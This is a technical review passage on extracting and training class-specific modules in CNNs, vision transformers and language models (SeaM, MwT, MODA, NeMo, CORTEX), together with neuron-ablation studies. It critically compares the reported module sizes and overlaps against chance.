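Combining the best module for each class from ten networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, beat the best of the ten networks by about 5 points on average. The gain is useful to engineers, but it doesn't require networks to have natural class modules, because the combination also draws on several networks trained on different images.

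### Searching for individual weights

SeaM, which Qi and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper on re-engineering, applies the same idea to individual weights. It starts with every weight, then minimises the sum of the classification error and the share of weights kept. Each weight either keeps its original value or becomes zero, and a newly trained output layer makes the prediction.

SeaM's modules are far smaller than the earlier ones. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a module kept 4% of the weights and answered its yes-or-no question with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for the intact network. Across six test settings, SeaM kept 10% of the weights on average and improved accuracy by 5.9 points. SeaM also works for groups of classes. On 64 groups of ImageNet classes, modules that each sorted images within one group averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the intact ResNet-50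 and 75.6% for networks trained from scratch on each group.

A comparison within CIFAR-100 suggests that classes share many of the weights they need. In a ResNet-20 with 280,000 weights, a module for one class kept about 30,000, while a module that distinguished five related classes kept about 40,000. Five separate modules would have needed about 150,000 in total. Qi and colleagues suggest that different classes contain the same features, so some of the weights for one class can also be used for another. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of module perform different tasks.

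These methods replaced the 2020 approach as a practical way to cut modules from trained networks. Modular training, which encourages separate parts to form during learning, has also produced smaller kernel-based modules than GradSplitter.

### Whether the modules existed before the cut

In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), Rajan's lab describes its first result as showing that "decomposition is possible at all". That is correct for an engineer who wants a working module, but the result doesn't show whether the network already had separate parts or the method created them.

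None of the image studies retrained the weights that the modules kept, which counts in their favour. The modules use the original values, except for those that Pan and Rajan averaged when merging outputs. But the later methods also fit a mask, and often an extra layer. The table compares the methods on networks with ten classes. The fourth column multiplies the average share kept by ten, which gives the average number of modules that contain a given weight, neuron or kernel.

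| Method | Unit | Share kept | Modules containing each unit, on average | What the method fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, fully connected networks | weight | 66% | 6.6 | nothing |
| Activations, CNNs | position in a channel | 56% | 5.6 | nothing |
| Learned masks | weight | 10% | 1.0 | mask and output layer |
| CNNSplitter | kernel | 57% | 5.7 | mask |
| GradSplitter | kernel | 37% | 3.7 | mask and two small layers |
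| SeaM | weight | 4–11% | 0.4–1.1 | mask and output layer |

Ten modules can be completely separate only if they keep, on average, at most 10% of the network each, so most of these methods could not have produced separate modules. If each of two modules keeps 66% of a network, they must share at least 32% of it. A module that keeps the whole network is exactly as accurate as the original but is no evidence that the classes can be separated, and a module that keeps two thirds is little better evidence.

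High accuracy is also less surprising than it looks, because trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. The CNNSplitter study found that some layers can lose 90% of their kernels while accuracy falls by no more than one point. The modules for every class could drop those same kernels, and their small size would then reflect this redundancy rather than kernels specializing in particular classes.

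Comparing each module with a random module of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations, but Pan and Rajan's two studies and *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* report no such comparison. GradSplitter and SeaM are compared mainly with intact networks, rival methods and networks trained from scratch.

The closest experiment to a random control used CNNSplitter but grouped kernels at random instead of by their response to the class. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 36.5% in the plain CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and from 93.9% to 25.1% in the one trained on SVHN. In the residual networks, it fell by less than 1.5 points on either dataset, so grouping by response mattered little there. This is not a test of random modules, because the genetic algorithm still chose which random groups to keep. It may also simply have failed to find good modules in the plain networks.

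Modules that keep 10% of the weights or less are small enough that they don't have to overlap, but they depend more on the search, which can find working modules even in an untrained network. A SeaM module can also do better on its task than the intact network does, in which case it is not simply a copy of how that network recognised the class. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mask fitting the new task, so choosing a mask is itself a kind of training.

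## Training vision transformers to use separate neurons for each class

When a network is trained in the ordinary way, its classes may share neurons, and modules extracted from it keep that overlap. Modular training changes the loss so that it is lower when the network uses the same neurons for images of one class and different neurons for images of other classes. Qi and colleagues introduced this approach for CNNs, and Bi and colleagues, including several members of the first team, extended it to vision transformers.

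### Two methods for convolutional networks

Qi and colleagues call their method MwT, for "modularizing while training". Its mask generators give each image a mask, with a number from 0 to just under 1 for every kernel. The Jaccard index counts kernels only as used or unused, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. During training, MwT therefore compares masks by cosine similarity, which changes smoothly. Two masks have a similarity of 0 if no kernel is active in both, and 1 if they are proportional to each other. The loss is

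classification loss + α(1 − S) + βD

where S is the average similarity between masks of images from the same class, and D is the average similarity between masks of images from different classes. Qi and colleagues set α between 0.5 and 1.3 and β between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the network and dataset.

Lowering D alone would not produce good modules. When Qi and colleagues left out the term with S, cohesion dropped quickly along with coupling, which means that images of the same class came to use different kernels. A module would then need more kernels to serve all the images of its class.

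Across VGG-16 and ResNet-18, each trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MwT networks averaged 93.3% accuracy, against 94.3% with ordinary training. Modules kept 20.5% of the kernels on average, with a cohesion of 0.96 and a coupling of 0.24. Qi and colleagues compared MwT with CNNSplitter, the genetic algorithm that cuts modules from ordinary networks, on two other CNNs. MwT's modules kept 15% of the kernels, compared with 57% for CNNSplitter's. MwT also lost less accuracy (1.1 points against 2.9) and took half as long, counting both training and modularization. Average coupling was 0.22 for MwT and 0.58 for CNNSplitter, but modules of these sizes would overlap by 0.08 and 0.40 by chance. The smaller size of MwT's modules could therefore account for about nine tenths of the improvement in coupling.

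Ngo and colleagues do without mask generators. Their method, MODA, applies similar terms directly to each layer's activations after ReLU, using the average activation of each channel in convolutional layers:

classification loss + (1 − S) + D + 0.3A

Here S and D compare activations instead of masks, and A is the average total activation per image. The last term pushes weak activations to exactly zero, and a neuron with zero activation counts as unused. Adding this term made modules 18% smaller on average and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

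MODA's modules work without fine-tuning, probably because the network never relied on masks that disappear when a module is extracted. On CIFAR-10 tasks, they averaged 94.5% accuracy without fine-tuning, almost as high as the ordinary VGG-16, while MwT's modules averaged 47.9%. GradSplitter's modules, cut from an ordinary network, did about as well as MODA's (94.7%), but they contained 59% of the weights, compared with under 3% for MODA's.

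The separation largely disappeared with more classes. On 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the average ResNet-18 module kept 98% of the network's weights. VGG-16 modules kept only 9%, but any two shared nearly 8% of the network, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.78. On 100 dog breeds, the index was about 0.88. Training had found weights that hardly any class needed but had not divided the rest between the classes. The networks still classified about as well as ordinary ones, so this lack of separation could not be detected from their accuracy.

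### A mask for every neuron

MwT works on kernels, and a vision transformer has almost none. Since attention heads are too few to divide among ten classes, Bi and colleagues give every output of every linear layer its own mask entry. They call the method NeMo. It places a mask generator beside each linear layer in the attention and MLP parts, and trains the generators together with the network. For each image, a layer and its generator work as follows:

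1. The layer computes its usual output for every token.
2. NeMo averages the layer's input over all tokens, which leaves one vector for the whole image, and feeds that vector to the generator.
3. The generator produces one number per neuron and applies two functions to it. Tanh squeezes the number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.
4. NeMo multiplies each neuron's output by its number, for every token.

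Averaging over tokens saves a great deal of computation, and it means that one mask covers the whole image. Even if a photograph shows a cat in one corner and grass everywhere else, each neuron is available either to all of the photograph's patches or to none.

Bi and colleagues found that adding up separate cohesion and coupling losses, as MwT does, worked poorly in transformers, which have about ten times as many neurons as the CNNs have kernels. They replaced the sum with a loss from contrastive learning, a family of methods that train networks to represent similar items alike and dissimilar items differently. Let cᵢ be the average cosine similarity between masks of images from class i, and let kᵢⱼ be the average similarity between masks from classes i and j. Then

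W = average of exp(cᵢ/τ) over all classes

B = average of exp(kᵢⱼ/τ) over all pairs of classes

contrastive loss = −log( W / (W + B) )

The total loss is the classification loss plus α times the contrastive loss. Bi and colleagues mostly set the temperature constant τ to 0.2.

The exponentials give more weight to the most similar pairs of classes. With τ = 0.2, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 adds e⁴, or about 55, to the sum used to compute B, while a pair with a similarity of 0.2 adds e¹, or about 2.7. Training therefore mainly separates classes with similar masks, which might be cats and dogs, and has less effect on classes whose masks already differ. In MwT, by contrast, reducing the similarity of any pair by 0.1 lowers the loss by the same amount.

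The contrastive loss also falls more slowly as the masks of different classes separate, so a network gains very little from removing the last of the overlap. If every mask is the same, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If all masks within a class have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.20 when masks from different classes have a similarity of 0.6, 0.05 when they have a similarity of 0.3, and 0.01 when they have nothing in common.

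The loss has no term for module size. Modules shrink because ten masks can avoid overlapping only if they keep, on average, at most 10% of the neurons each. The loss also uses the masks' numerical values, whereas the coupling score counts any neuron with a value above zero. Two classes can therefore share many barely active neurons while hardly increasing the loss.

The settings mainly affect module size. In tests on VGG-16, raising α made modules smaller and gradually reduced accuracy. Cohesion was very low at a temperature of 0.1, and the network kept more neurons at 0.5. For the transformers, Bi and colleagues used an α of 0.1 or 0.2.

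### From image masks to modules

After training, Bi and colleagues run the training images through the network again and record the masks each image produces. To build the cat module, they keep the neurons whose mask values are above zero for more than 90% of the cat images, as in MwT, and delete the rest.

The query and key layers keep only the entries in both of their masks, while the value layer has its own mask. At residual connections, MwT pads both outputs with zeros, but NeMo pads only the earlier layer's output, because padding the later one adds calculations whose result is always zero.

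Bi and colleagues do not describe adjusting for the rescaling that LayerNorm can cause when neurons are removed. Later fine-tuning may correct for this, among other things.

To build a classifier for several classes, NeMo keeps every neuron that belongs to at least one of those classes' modules. If the cat module consists of neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the dog module of 3 and 4, the merged module has neurons 1 to 4, with one copy of neuron 3. NeMo then adds a new output layer to the merged module and fine-tunes it, as MwT does. In these reuse experiments, Bi and colleagues also keep the first of the transformer's twelve blocks whole to protect accuracy.

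### Accuracy and module size

Bi and colleagues tested two models of width 384: a ViT and a DeiT, which is a version of the ViT designed to learn from less data. They trained both from random weights for 200 passes through the training data. The last column of the table adds the overlap expected by chance between two random masks that keep the same share of neurons as the modules.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Modular accuracy | Neurons kept | Cohesion | Coupling | Chance overlap |
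|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 77.20% | 76.57% | 8.03% | 0.906 | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| ViT, SVHN | 94.34% | 92.78% | 9.21% | 0.910 | 0.223 | 0.048 |
| ViT, Fashion-MNIST | 92.61% | 91.58% | 12.04% | 0.928 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 78.40% | 78.26% | 15.02% | 0.969 | 0.139 | 0.081 |
| DeiT, SVHN | 95.29% | 91.70% | 11.92% | 0.926 | 0.199 | 0.063 |
| DeiT, Fashion-MNIST | 91.75% | 91.32% | 13.32% | 0.937 | 0.113 | 0.071 |
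| Average | 88.27% | 87.04% | 11.59% | 0.929 | 0.141 | 0.062 |

Modular training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and only DeiT on SVHN lost more than 1.6 points. These scores are for the whole network with its mask generators attached, so they do not depend on fine-tuning. The masks switch neurons off during the test, but the pattern of active neurons could still carry class information to later layers, as it could with MwT.

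Bi and colleagues also adapted MwT to work on single neurons and ran it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not on Fashion-MNIST. Across those four combinations of network and dataset, accuracy averaged 84.8% for NeMo, 80.0% for MwT and 86.3% for ordinary training. The paper's text compares MwT's 80.0% with 87.0% for NeMo, but this exaggerates NeMo's lead because the 87.0% includes the two Fashion-MNIST networks. Much of the 4.8-point gap comes from DeiT on SVHN, where MwT reached only 78.7%. Without that network, NeMo leads by about 2 points.

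NeMo's advantage in module size is more consistent. Its modules kept an average of 11% of the neurons across the four combinations, compared with 26% for MwT's. The two methods are closer in CNNs. Over eight combinations of network and dataset, both had an accuracy of about 92.5%, and NeMo's modules kept 12.8% of the kernels, compared with 17.6% for MwT's.

### More overlap than chance

In all six transformers, the modules overlap more than random masks of the same size would, so even the average coupling of 0.141 is above chance. If all modules in a network are the same size, each CIFAR-10 module in the ViT has about 3,330 neurons, and two modules share about 500, compared with about 270 for two random masks. On SVHN, each digit's module has about 3,820 neurons, and two modules share about 1,390, or more than a third, compared with 350 by chance.

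Bi and colleagues repeated the SVHN experiment with ten random seeds, and coupling had a standard deviation of 0.018. The excess over chance on SVHN is almost ten times that, so variation between seeds does not explain it. The ViT's excess is only 0.039 on CIFAR-10 and 0.026 on Fashion-MNIST. If coupling varies as much between runs on those datasets, neither result would be convincing alone, but DeiT also exceeds chance on both.

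One likely reason is that the classes need some of the same processing. A network has to find the strokes in a house number before it can tell a 3 from an 8. Neurons that do this would be useful in all ten modules, and removing them from nine would hurt accuracy more than it would improve the contrastive loss. The classes in CIFAR-10, such as frogs and ships, may share less processing. But similarity between classes cannot be the whole explanation, because Fashion-MNIST's coupling is close to chance even though several of its classes, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, look very alike.

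Random masks could produce the same numbers if the modules kept a larger share of neurons in some layers than in others. For example, if every SVHN module kept 62% of the neurons in the same twelfth of the ViT and 4.4% elsewhere, each would still keep 9.2% overall, but random masks with this layout would have a coupling of 0.22, which matches the reported value. On CIFAR-10, keeping 33% of one twelfth and about 6% of the rest would be enough.

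Some unevenness across layers is likely. In the VGG-16 that Ngo and colleagues trained, modules shared nearly all the weights of the earliest layers. NeMo may be uneven for an additional reason, which is that the generators in its first block receive an average over patches that attention has barely begun to combine. This average probably contains too little information about the image for the masks to differ much between classes. Bi and colleagues do not report retention for each layer, so it is unclear from the scores whether different classes rely on the same neurons or merely on the same layers.

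Relative to chance overlap, NeMo does not separate classes any better than MwT. On CIFAR-10, coupling in the ViT was 1.9 times chance with both methods. On SVHN, it was 1.6 times chance with MwT and 4.6 times chance with NeMo, and the results for DeiT are similar. NeMo's smaller modules account for its lower raw coupling. However, the ratio of coupling to chance tends to be high when chance overlap is very small.

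### Two-class modules that are too large

The paper's figures for merged modules do not fit its figures for single classes. If each class's module keeps 8.03% of the CIFAR-10 ViT, a merged module for two classes can keep at most 16.06% on average. With the reported coupling, it should keep about 14.9%. Bi and colleagues report 18.80%, averaged over ten randomly chosen pairs of classes. On SVHN, the limit is 18.4%, the expected value is 15.1% and the reported value is 20.2%. The DeiT figures stay below the limit but exceed the expected values by about 10%. The calculation works well for CNNs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gives 25.8%, which matches the reported figure.

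The first block does not explain the difference. Bi and colleagues say that they left it intact and that their retention rates cover only the other eleven blocks. The 8.03% cannot include a complete first block, because one block in twelve makes up 8.33% of the neurons. If the 8.03% covers all twelve blocks, with masks applied to the first as well, the rate in the other eleven would be at most 8.8%, even if the first block had lost every neuron, and two classes could keep at most 17.5%.

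The merged modules may come from a lower threshold or a different training run, or the ten pairs may happen to include classes with large modules. MwT's two-class modules for the same ViT also exceed their limit (44.5% against 41.1%), so the cause is probably the experiment rather than NeMo itself.

Coupling exceeds chance whichever figure is right. A two-class module of 18.80% would imply about 10.2% for each class and raise chance overlap from 0.042 to 0.054, still below the coupling of 0.081. On SVHN, chance overlap would rise to 0.066, far below the coupling of 0.223.

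### What fine-tuning may hide

After fine-tuning, NeMo's merged modules from the CIFAR-10 ViT reached 94.6% accuracy on two classes, 83.5% on five and 76.2% on all ten. MwT's modules reached 95.1%, 81.7% and 74.3%, but used many more neurons. NeMo's two-class modules required about a seventh of the whole ViT's computation.

The ten-class module contains every neuron that belongs to any class. It keeps only 58% of the neurons in the blocks that NeMo cuts, yet it almost matches the full modular network. The other 42% are in no module, and the network can do without them after fine-tuning. On SVHN the ten-class module keeps 46% of the neurons, while ten random masks of the reported size would together cover 62%, which is another sign that the digit modules share a common part.

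Bi and colleagues compare the accuracy of these merged modules only with that of MwT's. They do not report the accuracy of an ordinary transformer on the same two-class tasks, or that of a module of randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer and the same fine-tuning. Without the random module, it is unclear how much of the 94.6% comes from choosing the right neurons. Testing the modules without fine-tuning, as Ngo and colleagues did with MwT's convolutional modules, would also help.

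In one example, Bi and colleagues trained a ViT to distinguish aeroplanes, cars and hands, extracted the module for hands, and fine-tuned it to recognise the gestures in rock-paper-scissors. The module reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for a whole network prepared in the ordinary way. It kept 47.6% of the neurons and needed 63% less computation, which makes it useful to engineers. But the original network was never trained to distinguish the gestures, so the module learned at least part of its new task during fine-tuning, and a random half of the network might have learned it as well.

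### What modular training can show

The contrastive loss uses the class labels to decide which masks to make similar and which to push apart, so the network is trained directly to separate the classes. Bi and colleagues show that a small vision transformer can classify small images almost as accurately with mostly separate neurons for ten classes as without them. This is informative because the classes might have depended on so much shared processing that separating them ruined accuracy. The result does not show that an ordinary ViT has class modules. If anything, the need for a special loss suggests that ordinary training leaves classes more entangled.

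The transformers were also weak classifiers of natural images. The ordinary ViT reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% for the ordinary VGG-16. A network that has learned little about cats may lose less accuracy when it has to use separate neurons for cats and dogs. A stronger transformer might lose more accuracy from modular training, or less if it has more spare capacity.

Specialised parts can also form when the loss term that encourages them doesn't use labels. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained a small CNN in which groups of neurons compete for each image. Related classes ended up with the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. But here, too, the loss rewarded sending different images to different groups.

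### Larger and pretrained networks

Width alone does not make modules cleaner. Bi and colleagues compared three sizes of ViT. The dataset was apparently Fashion-MNIST, since the middle-sized model has the same scores as in their main experiment.

| ViT | Neurons | Accuracy | Neurons kept | Coupling | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | about 14,000 | 90.4% | 15.7% | 0.194 | 0.085 |
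| Small | about 41,000 | 91.6% | 12.0% | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| Base | about 83,000 | 91.2% | 15.5% | 0.211 | 0.084 |

ViT-Base has six times as many neurons as the tiny version, but its modules kept the same share of their model's neurons and overlapped slightly more. NeMo still outperformed MwT at every size, most clearly in ViT-Base, where MwT's modules kept 41% of the neurons.

The number of classes is a harder limit. Bi and colleagues tried to train a ViT with NeMo on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that training takes days or weeks and that performance falls as classes are added. They attribute this to having fewer neurons for each class. In the ViT of width 384, a thousand separate modules would have about 41 neurons each, spread over 72 linear layers, so most layers would have no neuron for a given class. Relaxing the penalty on overlap only partly helped. MODA's results with 100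 classes also suggest that the number of classes is a limit.

A pretrained language model was also harder to divide. Bi and colleagues gave CodeBERT, a model pretrained on six programming languages, three passes of modular training with one module per language. The modules kept 39% of the neurons on average, while six modules with no shared neurons could average at most 17%. After fine-tuning on a test of whether two Java programs do the same thing, the Java module scored 96.6%, against 98.6% for the whole model. The languages may have more in common than the image classes do, or three passes may be too few to separate neurons that the languages came to share during pretraining.

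Object detection gave the weakest separation. In a detector for aircraft, playgrounds, overpasses and oil tanks in aerial photographs, cohesion was 0.999 and coupling 0.78, which means the masks barely depended on what the image showed. Bi and colleagues attribute the weak separation partly to the small dataset of 976 images, and suggest that locating objects requires information from the whole scene.

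Bi and colleagues published NeMo in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in May 2026. The most relevant later experiment on large models, in *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026), concerns text. It used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, language models with about 8 and 32 billion weights, and a model with 160 million. Meng, Tang and Wong argue that MwT and MODA can discourage useful sharing because both penalise any similarity between classes. Their method therefore has a shared module as well as one for each of six domains, such as code, mathematics and legal text.

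CORTEX divides the weights into groups, each covering one attention head or a block of MLP neurons. During training, it compares the changes that each domain's data would make to a group. If these changes are in similar directions, the group moves towards the shared module. If one domain's change is unusually large and differs from the others, the group moves towards that domain's module and then learns mainly from that domain's data. A group can belong partly to several modules.

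CORTEX includes a control that the NeMo experiments lack. Meng and colleagues trained other copies of the models with the same update rule but a fixed, random assignment of groups to modules. They then removed each domain module and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose on that module's domain and on the other five.

| Model | Assignment | Rise on own domain | Average rise on other domains |
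|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | random | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 160 million weights | learned | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-8B | learned | 0.156 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | random | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | learned | 0.166 | 0.006 |

Learned modules were far more specific to their domains than random ones. In the 160-million-weight model and Qwen3-8B, Meng and colleagues also shuffled the learned assignments and removed weights of the same total magnitude, and the learned modules were again more selective. Without the shared module, the smallest model's accuracy on a set of artificial tasks fell from 97.6% to 95.6%, and all six of its domain modules became less selective. A separate module for the work that domains have in common apparently made the rest easier to separate. A loss that penalises all overlap does not allow for such a module.

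Randomly assigned modules still became specialised. In Qwen3-8B, removing one raised the loss on its own domain more than three times as much as on the others. Its groups had no special connection to that domain beforehand, so the update rule must have created the specialisation.

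## Removing the neurons tied to one class

If a network was trained with no reward for keeping its classes in separate neurons, removing neurons can show how far ordinary training separated them. If removing some neurons ruins the network's recognition of cats and harms nothing else, the network needs those neurons to recognize cats and for little else. Choosing which neurons to remove is the hard part, because recognizing a class may not depend on the neurons that respond to it most.

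### An older dispute about selective neurons

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers debated this question for single neurons. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues scored how strongly each neuron favours one class:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron's class selectivity is (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy would fall when they removed it.

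Overall accuracy can hide severe damage to one class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but could significantly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and the unit's selectivity helped predict that reduction.

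Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by adding a term to the training loss that raised or lowered selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Raising selectivity made networks less accurate. Ordinary training produces neurons that matter more for some classes than for others, but a network can work about as well with much less of this specialisation.

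### Removing thousands of neurons at once

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, removed much larger sets of neurons from a ViT-Base model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. The superclasses include fish, "vehicles 1" (such as bicycles, buses and trains) and "vehicles 2" (such as tractors, tanks and rockets). The experiment therefore tests groups of related classes rather than single ones.

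They studied only the neurons in the wide layer of each MLP, after the activation function. ViT-Base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of these. Each neuron gets a score for each superclass:

score = (average absolute activation on images of the superclass) / (average absolute activation on all of CIFAR-100)

The paper prints this ratio inverted, but the method only makes sense with the ratio as written here, because the inverted one would select the neurons least tied to the superclass. Pochinkov and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the superclass had fallen by 50% in one experiment and 80% in another. They selected 12.5% of the neurons on average, or about 4,600, with a spread of 6 percentage points between superclasses.

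Like Pan and Rajan's activation-based method, this score doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output. A neuron that averages 0.3 on fish and 0.1 overall scores 3, even if it has no effect on later layers. The fish logits may depend heavily on a neuron that averages 2.0 on fish and 1.9 overall, but it scores only 1.05.

Neurons are removed until the target superclass loses accuracy, so the informative result is the damage to the other 19 superclasses. At the 50% target, this damage was fairly selective and was greater for superclasses that resembled the target. Insects and other invertebrates lost accuracy together, as did fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. Removing one superclass's neurons could hurt a second superclass more than removing the second's neurons hurt the first. The sets of removed neurons differed in size, which may explain some of this asymmetry, since removing more neurons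 tends to do more damage to every superclass.

At the 80% target, much of the selectivity disappeared. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still carried a strong signal about the class. Removing more neurons also means removing lower-ranked ones, which favour the superclass less and probably serve other classes more. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it lacks a comparison with random sets of neurons of the same size.

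### The same pattern in an untrained network

Pochinkov and colleagues also compared the selected sets by measuring what share of the neurons selected for one superclass were also selected for another. If the sets were chosen at random, this share would be expected to equal the fraction of all neurons in the other set, or 12.5% on average. When they repeated the scoring on a ViT with random weights, the overall pattern of overlaps was quite similar, although the sizes of the overlaps differed. The scoring can therefore select "fish neurons" that overlap with "aquatic mammal neurons" even in an untrained network.

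They interpret the resemblance as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains small subnetworks that could learn the task well on their own. But testing that idea would require training those subnetworks, and the overlaps could have a simpler cause in the images themselves.

Each neuron in an untrained layer computes a random weighted sum of its inputs. Let a be the difference between the average fish image and the average of all images, and let b be the same difference for aquatic mammals. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, then across neurons the correlation between the responses to a and b equals the cosine similarity of a and b. Both kinds of animal often appear against blue water, so a and b probably point in similar directions. Neurons whose random weights make them respond strongly to blue will then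 score highly for both superclasses.

If a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each superclass selects the 12.5% of neurons that respond most, about 36% of the fish neurons will also be aquatic mammal neurons. This calculation leaves out the activation function and the division by each neuron's usual activation, but it shows how overlap far above chance can arise without any learning. Residual connections could carry the same colour signal into later layers.

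Training did change the overlaps in three ways. More pairs of superclasses had overlaps near the median. The most extreme overlaps shrank, roughly in proportion to how dissimilar the classes seemed. And some similar superclasses that had shared few neurons, such as the two groups of vehicles, came to share many more. The vehicle result is the best evidence that training contributed to the overlaps, because the same images had produced little overlap in the random network. But it suggests that training led related classes to share more neurons, rather than giving each class a separate set.

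Pochinkov and colleagues used only one random network, so it is unclear how much the pattern varies with the random weights. If image statistics cause the pattern, other random networks should show much the same one, and so should scores computed from random weighted sums of the pixels.

### Groups of neurons and extracted experts

The selected neurons might also belong to larger groups that formed during training. To look for such groups, Pochinkov and colleagues used MoEfication, which turns a trained network's MLP layers into a mixture of experts. Each token then passes through only some groups of neurons, called experts. They divided each MLP layer of the ViT into 96 groups of 32 neurons with similar incoming weights, then checked whether each superclass's neurons were concentrated in a few groups or spread evenly across all of them.

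The neurons grouped together more strongly in the trained ViT than in the random one, especially in early layers. Some of this grouping is almost automatic, because neurons with similar incoming weights respond to the same inputs and so get similar scores for every superclass. The difference from the random network shows that training produced groups of similar neurons, but these groups need not be specific to any class. For example, a group of early-layer neurons that detects blue would score highly for several superclasses.

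Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, started from activations and let the data decide how many experts each layer has. They worked with DeiT models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

1. Record the activations in the wide MLP layer for many individual tokens, and cluster the tokens by their activations. If a layer shows no distinct clusters, leave it unchanged.
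2. For each cluster, build an expert from the neurons that vary most within it, adding neurons until they account for 80% of the variance. Experts may share neurons, and the method deletes any neuron that no expert uses.
3. Send each new token to the expert whose average input it most resembles.

In DeiT-Base, the method found no clusters in the first six of the twelve layers. In the seventh, the first with experts, tokens from goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs were spread fairly evenly across the experts. In the last layer, tokens from each of these classes went disproportionately to particular experts. An even split there would send about 8% of tokens to each expert, which implies around a dozen experts for 1,000 classes, far too few for each class to have its own. Fire engines, garbage trucks, pickups and tow trucks used nearly the same mixture of experts, which was close to the average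 for all of ImageNet. Shark-like classes also had similar mixtures to one another, but these differed from the average.

The experts seem to correspond to kinds of image patch rather than to classes. Their number and size became more stable once the sample reached about 500 images, which is too few to include all 1,000 classes. Berisha and colleagues attribute this stability to tokens that many classes share.

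Tests with random replacements show how much fine-tuning can make up for a poor choice of neurons. The complete method cut DeiT-Base's computation by 36%, which lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 68.5%. Thirty passes of fine-tuning raised it to 80.1%. With random clusters, neurons and routing, the fine-tuned model reached 58.6%. With the real clusters but random neurons and routing, it reached 75.4%. Choosing the neurons by variance added 2.3 points, and proper routing added another 2.4. Most of the gain over the fully random version therefore did not depend on which neurons each expert contained.

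### Attention heads that add to one class score

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, looked for the attention heads that contribute most to each ImageNet class in a ViT-B/32, a ViT-Base with patches 32 pixels wide. The classification head holds one weight vector per class, and the class's logit rises when the class token points in that direction. For each class, they took 200 training images, compared each attention head's output at the class token with the class's weight vector, and kept the three heads with the highest average cosine similarity. They call these the class's recognition module.

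The heads lay mainly in the final layers. Su and colleagues multiplied their output by a number between −1 and 1, where 1 leaves the network unchanged. Scaling the heads down could reduce accuracy on the target class to 0%, but it also somewhat increased the error over all classes.

Only the setting of 0 corresponds to ablation. A negative setting reverses the heads' output, so heads that raised the "tabby cat" logit now lower it. The model's failure at negative settings shows that the heads can push its answer away from the class, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model needs them. Some effect is also likely because the heads were selected for already pointing towards the class.

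The modules must also overlap. ViT-B/32 has 144 heads, so if each of 1,000 classes has a module of three heads, the average head belongs to about 21 modules. If all the modules were in the final layer, its twelve heads would allow only 220 different sets of three, so some classes would have identical modules. One head can still contribute to many classes separately, by writing a cat direction for cat images and a truck direction for truck images. The class-specific unit may then be a direction in the head's output rather than the whole head.

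Removing one class from a set of 1,000 can raise the overall error by at most 0.1 percentage points, so any larger rise means the network also got worse at other classes. Su and colleagues suspect that these classes were similar to the removed one, much as related superclasses were affected in the neuron-removal experiment.

### A single neuron in each layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, removed far fewer neurons: a "path" of one per layer, chosen from the wide MLP layers separately for each image. To score a set of neurons, their method scales them together from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct class responds along the way. It builds the path layer by layer, each time adding the neuron that gives the highest combined score.

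The table shows how setting the chosen neurons to zero changed accuracy. The MAE model has nearly the same design as ViT-B/16 but was first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

| How they chose the neurons | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation in each layer | +0.07% | −0.15% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Earlier gradient method | −0.50% | −1.24% | −1.41% | −15.67% |
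| Neuron path | −2.40% | −3.81% | −5.28% | −26.50% |

Removing twelve of almost 37,000 neurons can clearly have an effect, but its size depends heavily on how the network was trained. Removing the most active neurons had little effect in the three ordinary ViTs, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing neurons by activation. Pochinkov and colleagues instead used activation relative to other images, which may work better.

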